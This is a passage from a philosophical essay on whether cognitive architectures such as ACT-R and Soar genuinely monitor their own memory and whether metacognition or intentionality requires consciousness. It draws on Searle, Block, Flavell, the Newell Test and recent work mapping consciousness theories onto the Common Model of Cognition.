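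On Proust's view, as Langland-Hassan reports it, feelings represent properties of the "vehicle", the neural activity that carries a mental state's content, rather than the content itself. Langland-Hassan objects that Proust's model of the process is computational, so different physical systems could run it, and its later stages should not be tied to neural properties. ACT-R suggests a way around this objection. The time a search takes on the model's clock is a property of the processing, not of the retrieved fact, and it does not depend on whether neurons or silicon carry out the search. A timing rule could respond to this time without representing neurons or the content of the memory.

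Even if a program can refer to its internal states, such reference is too common to show that it has metacognition. When a word processor cannot find a file, the failure may produce an error code that prompts the program to look in another folder. An ACT-R model with one rule for failed retrievals does little more. A richer model could differ by using information about the failure in more ways, such as combining it with stored information about its memory, explaining the failure or deciding that another attempt is not worth the time. Unlike the word processor, the Wordle agent does this. Whether the stored words are genuine memories is a separate issue.

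### Is simulated monitoring really monitoring?

Nolte and colleagues say that researchers on cognitive architectures generally use "thought" as a metaphor when they apply it to machines. "Monitoring" does not have to be a metaphor. If it means receiving information about a process and using it to regulate that process, then a program that does both is literally monitoring, just as a chess program literally plays chess, whereas a program that simulates a storm does not produce one.

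When ACT-R runs, the computer actually searches the stored chunks, and the signal that reaches the buffer depends on whether the search succeeds. Deleting a chunk or lowering its activation can change that signal, and therefore what the model does next, even if the question on the screen stays the same. So the model monitors its own retrieval. A script that printed "I'm not sure" after every large sum could sound more human, but it would only be imitating a person who monitors their retrieval, because no change to its memory would affect what it printed.

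Parts of the same run are still imitations, such as the time that passes on the model's simulated clock. If a psychologist uses the model to represent a particular student, the model's failed search also represents the student's failure to remember. The program has no access to the student's memory, so it monitors its own search while simulating the student's monitoring.

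## Whether consciousness is required

Nobody has shown that an ACT-R model feels anything when it fails to recall a sum. Some philosophers think that if the model has no experiences, it cannot have thoughts about sums or its own memory, however well it monitors its searches.

### Arguments for the requirement

Searle's argument starts from a thought's "aspectual shape", the way it presents its object. Someone who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, although the two are the same substance. Searle argued around 1990 that no description of neurons or behaviour could fully capture aspectual shape. But while a person is asleep, nothing seems to be happening in their brain except neural activity. Searle concludes that an unconscious desire for water counts as a mental state only because it could become conscious. In his view, brain processes that could never become conscious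 are biological processes that aren't about anything.

If ACT-R is a true theory of people, its stored facts could meet Searle's standard for being about something, because a stored fact can reach a buffer and its human counterpart could be a belief that comes to mind. People cannot bring activations or rules of ACT-R's kind to mind, so by the same standard these would be mechanisms that are not about anything. In the program itself, even the stored facts would fail the standard unless running the program could produce experience, and Searle denies that running a program is enough for that.

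Other philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, hold that the most basic kind of aboutness comes from experience itself. Seeing a red block seems to present something red and solid before anyone interprets the experience. This view might solve the problem of the mislabelled mug. The robot arm's behaviour may fit "block" and "block or red mug" equally well, but people usually seem to know which they mean, and on this view they know because of experience. It is unclear how experience could settle this. Feeling that one means "block" does not determine whether the next object on the table counts as a block, and Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, although he meant different trees by the two words.

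One of the founding definitions of metacognition seems to require consciousness. Flavell described metacognitive experiences as "any conscious cognitive or affective experiences that accompany and pertain to any intellectual enterprise", such as the sense of having a name on the tip of one's tongue. But Nolte and colleagues list two other parts of his account. One is metacognitive knowledge, such as knowing that you can solve a certain kind of equation. The other is metacognitive strategies, which they describe as subconscious, such as an automatic habit of making up mnemonics. Flavell thought that metacognitive knowledge, too, often influences people without entering their consciousness.

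### Representing and monitoring without awareness

The usual reply to all these arguments is that much human representation and monitoring is unconscious. People with damage to the brain's main visual area can often point to objects they say they cannot see. The natural explanation is that their brains represent where the objects are.

Monitoring can also happen without awareness. In 2010 Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists use a program that secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted others. The typists' fingers slowed down after real errors but not after inserted ones. But when asked, the typists tended to take the blame for the inserted errors and the credit for the corrections, so they slowed down after mistakes they did not know they had made. Lynne Reder and Christian Schunn argued in 1996 that people also choose between recalling and calculating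 an answer without being aware of what guides the choice.

Searle could answer that the slowing of typists' fingers after errors is only biology. That answer is consistent, but it means denying that the processes behind the slowing represent anything, even though psychologists explain the typists' behaviour by what those processes detect. Someone who follows Carruthers could accept that the fingers respond to errors but deny that this is metacognition, because the typist need not represent any mental state.

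According to higher-order theory, which *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) summarises, a mental state becomes conscious only when a separate, higher-order state represents it. David Rosenthal, the theory's best-known defender, holds that the higher-order state is usually unconscious. If he is right, people constantly represent their own mental states without being conscious of doing so, and this ability cannot require consciousness because consciousness depends on it.

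### Two meanings of "conscious"

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1995 that "conscious" has two meanings that people often confuse. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Nolte and colleagues illustrate the difference with spicy food. The burning taste is phenomenal, while the information that the food is spicy is accessible and can lead someone to add yoghurt.

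An ACT-R model's failure signal is accessible in a modest way, since any rule can test it, but the model's activations are not accessible. If only access consciousness is required, one can check whether a model has it by reading the model's rules. Searle, Horgan and Tienson mean phenomenal consciousness, which nobody knows how to check for in a program.

### How ACT-R's builders graded it

In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere assessed ACT-R against twelve criteria for a theory of the mind, taken from Newell, in what they called the Newell Test. The eighth criterion was self-awareness and a sense of self. To make this measurable, they asked whether a theory could reproduce subliminal perception, implicit learning and memory, and metacognition, and explain how these are useful to people.

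"The Newell Test for a Theory of Cognition" grades ACT-R "worse" on consciousness. The grades run from "best" to "worst" and rank a theory only against its own performance on the other criteria, so this one means that consciousness was among ACT-R's weaker criteria. Classical connectionism, the family of neural networks graded alongside ACT-R, also got a "worse", but that does not mean the two did equally well. ACT-R researchers had modelled implicit memory but had no account of subliminal perception or metacognition. Later models, such as Anderson and Fincham's model of reflection in mathematics, have begun to account for metacognition.

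Anderson and Lebiere admitted that they had tended to see consciousness as epiphenomenal, a by-product with no effects of its own. They still offered an interpretation in which people are potentially conscious of what is in ACT-R's buffers, and the activity of consciousness consists of rules processing those contents. They also defended keeping activations, the numbers that control access to facts, hidden. They argued that if these had to be explicit too, the system would be inefficient and would face an infinite regress.

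Several commentators objected to the treatment of the consciousness criterion. Joseph Agassi pointed out that people often act differently when they are conscious of what they are doing, and asked whether a model of the mind should reflect this. Morten Overgaard and Soeren Willert argued that a cognitive theory can at best explain access consciousness, and doubted that explaining consciousness was a realistic goal for cognitive science. Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord complained that the criterion left out phenomenal consciousness. They wrote that ACT-R cannot even begin to express what it feels like to taste chocolate ice cream. Wayne Gray and colleagues noted that people sometimes start using a strategy before they are aware of it and only later apply it deliberately, and that ACT-R had no mechanism for this change.

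Anderson and Lebiere replied that a theory like theirs could account for the aspects of consciousness that science can investigate, which might not include phenomenal consciousness. This is a reasonable limit for a scientific theory, but it means that even a grade of "best" on the eighth criterion would not satisfy someone who thinks intentionality requires experience.

### Looking for consciousness in the two architectures

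Bringsjord returned to the subject with Paul Bello of the US Naval Research Laboratory in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* (Bello and Bringsjord, 2017). The Common Model of Cognition was then called a standard model of the mind. They objected that anything with that name should account for consciousness, yet descriptions of ACT-R, Soar and Sigma hardly mention it and leave out self-consciousness entirely.

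They first consider the most favourable answer, that ACT-R and Soar already have consciousness under another name. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed, many specialised processes compete to place information in a shared workspace, which then broadcasts it to all of them. The information that wins this competition is conscious. Working memory in both architectures seems to serve as such a workspace.

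But the two architectures then give very different accounts of what an agent is conscious of. In a 2007 book, Anderson again identified conscious content with the contents of ACT-R's buffers, each of which holds one chunk. After 0.3 seconds, the adding model would be conscious only of its goal chunk and the chunk that links 6 to 7. Soar's working memory has no size limit, so an agent doing the same sum could be conscious of the whole number sequence at once. Bello and Bringsjord think that Soar is closer to what experience seems to be like, but that it leaves no obvious place for facts that influence behaviour without being conscious, as in subliminal priming. The timing would differ too, because ACT-R has to retrieve facts one at a time while Soar's rules match against everything in working memory.

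One could attribute more conscious content to ACT-R by also counting as conscious every fact whose activation is above the retrieval threshold. This at least separates conscious facts from unconscious ones. But Bello and Bringsjord object that researchers who identify these facts with working memory usually limit it to three to five items, while people seem to see far more than that at once. People may be able to report only a few items and have partly processed the rest of the scene, but then ACT-R has nothing that corresponds to the partly processed items.

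Laird suggested a different answer to Bello, in which conscious deliberation in Soar is what happens in substates and everything else is reaction. This has some appeal because the blocks agent would deliberate consciously the first time it met the tie and act automatically once it had learned a rule, much as people do with practice. But ACT-R has no substates, so it would have no counterpart to consciousness. Accepting the suggestion also means giving up the idea that availability makes information conscious, since working memory is available outside substates too. Bello and Bringsjord add that theories tying consciousness to impasses or conflicts do not easily explain conscious experience that occurs without them. Under Laird's suggestion, a Soar robot that saw an obstacle and steered around it without an impasse would not have seen it consciously.

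These arguments count against treating ACT-R and Soar as two versions of one theory of consciousness, but they are weaker evidence about either architecture alone. For example, ACT-R's sparseness may not be a defect, because people often miss large changes in a scene they believe they are seeing in full.

Bello and Bringsjord anticipate three replies:

- **Researchers don't agree about consciousness, so a consensus model should leave it out.** They answer that researchers don't agree about working memory either, and it is at the centre of the model.
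- **Consciousness belongs to a higher level than the architecture.** They answer that the model is supposed to produce higher abilities from the architecture plus knowledge and skills, and that consciousness is neither knowledge nor a skill.
- **A model of human-like minds doesn't need the distinction between conscious and unconscious.** They answer that the limited capacity of conscious thought is a main reason for the architectures' own limits, and that broadcasting lets all of a person's values affect a decision.

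The first answer is the strongest, but it proves less than they need. Researchers who disagree about working memory can test rival accounts of it against people's recall, but no comparable test exists for phenomenal consciousness. Bello and Bringsjord themselves say the model's makers could concede the point and choose a more modest name, such as one that refers to basic cognition instead of the mind.

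### Representing oneself as oneself

Bello and Bringsjord's discussion of the self is more relevant to metacognition. They accept that everything in such a model relates to the system that contains it, but deny that the system thereby represents itself. Someone driving home absentmindedly uses information about their own speed and position. If they then see that the police have pulled over another motorist and think "I should drive extra carefully now", they also represent themselves.

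The difference can change what a person does. In their example, Paul's colleagues are discussing their favourite candidate for director. Paul doesn't realise that they mean him, so he does nothing. Once he finds out, he may try hard to talk them out of choosing him. The favourite is the same person as before, but Paul now thinks of that person as himself.

A delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose Robot 7 receives the message "Robot 7 must return to its charger". Unless something in its memory or rules identifies it as Robot 7, it may store the message as a fact about some robot and carry on. A programmer can fix this with a rule that treats messages for Robot 7 as commands. The robot would then behave correctly in this case, but the rule would not give it a general idea of itself.

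Thoughts about oneself are also immune to one kind of mistake. Paul may think he is irritated when he is really hungry, but he cannot be wrong about who is having the thought. ACT-R's failure signal cannot misidentify whose memory failed, but only because it does not identify anyone. The signal can come only from the model's own memory, and it relates to the model without representing the model as itself. A system could monitor its memory well in this way, so self-representation matters mainly to those who follow Carruthers in requiring thoughts about one's own mind.

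### Recent attempts to apply theories of consciousness

In *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025), including some of the Common Model's creators, asked where four theories from neuroscience would locate consciousness in the model. They left out a fifth theory, which concerns the branches of individual neurons, because the model doesn't include anything that small.

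| Theory | What makes information conscious | Kind of consciousness | Where it would be in the Common Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Broadcasting to many processes | Access | Working memory |
| Integrated information | A unified structure of causes and effects | Phenomenal | The current state of a problem, in working memory |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback, local or global | Phenomenal if local, access if global | Declarative memory and perhaps perception if local; working memory if global |
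| Predictive processing and neurorepresentationalism | Rich representations that combine the senses with expectations | Phenomenal | Working memory |

The theories have fairly similar implications for access but different ones for experience. Recurrent processing theory, for example, would put phenomenal consciousness inside declarative memory, where the rest of the system cannot reach it, so a search for the number after 6 might involve an experience that the model could never report.

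The fit with integrated information theory is also doubtful. Rosenbloom and colleagues match the theory's physical system to a problem space, Soar's description of a task as possible states and the operators that lead between them. But the theory's defenders look at the physical causes in the hardware, and argue that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran. Rosenbloom and colleagues compare the theories without trying to choose between them, and do not claim that ACT-R or Soar is conscious.

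*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) states that ACT-R's buffers and Soar's working memory already do in practice what global workspace theory describes in the abstract. Bello and Bringsjord's comparison shows that this description must be loose if both architectures fit it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a much smaller system, two outer neurons connected to a small workspace, that also meets the theory's functional criteria. On an "ambitious" reading of the theory, even this could count as evidence of consciousness. Most people would sooner doubt that reading than accept that so few neurons have experience, and the same doubt then applies to using it as evidence that ACT-R and Soar are conscious.

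Researchers still disagree about which kind of consciousness the theory explains. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), some think the theory explains only access consciousness and leaves open why broadcasting should feel like anything, while the theory's proponents answer that global availability is central to what people mean by conscious experience.

Another framework counts metacognitive self-monitoring as a form of consciousness, which makes the question of whether metacognition requires consciousness partly circular. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* describes the framework's three levels: unconscious computation, information that is globally available for report and decisions, and self-monitoring. The framework sets aside what experience feels like. An ACT-R model that responds to a failed retrieval would have a little of both higher levels.

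### Accepting or rejecting the requirement

Someone who accepts that aboutness requires phenomenal consciousness cannot show that a model's symbols are about anything by reading its rules or by finding a close match with human data. They would need a theory of which systems have experiences, and the existing theories conflict. Until this is settled, they should regard the model's intentionality as unproven, or deny it if they agree with Searle that no program is enough to produce intentionality. The same applies to the model's metacognition, on any definition that requires aboutness.

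A narrower consciousness requirement rules out less. Someone who thinks that only Flavell's metacognitive experiences must be felt can still attribute metacognitive knowledge and strategies to a model. Someone who requires only access consciousness can count the failure signal and exclude the hidden activations. Laird and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they require information about the agent's thinking to reach working memory.

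Rejecting the requirement for consciousness removes an objection, but it doesn't show that either architecture has intentionality or metacognition. Someone who rejects it still has to explain why the robot is mistaken when it calls a mug a block, and why a rule for failed retrievals is more than a response to an error code.
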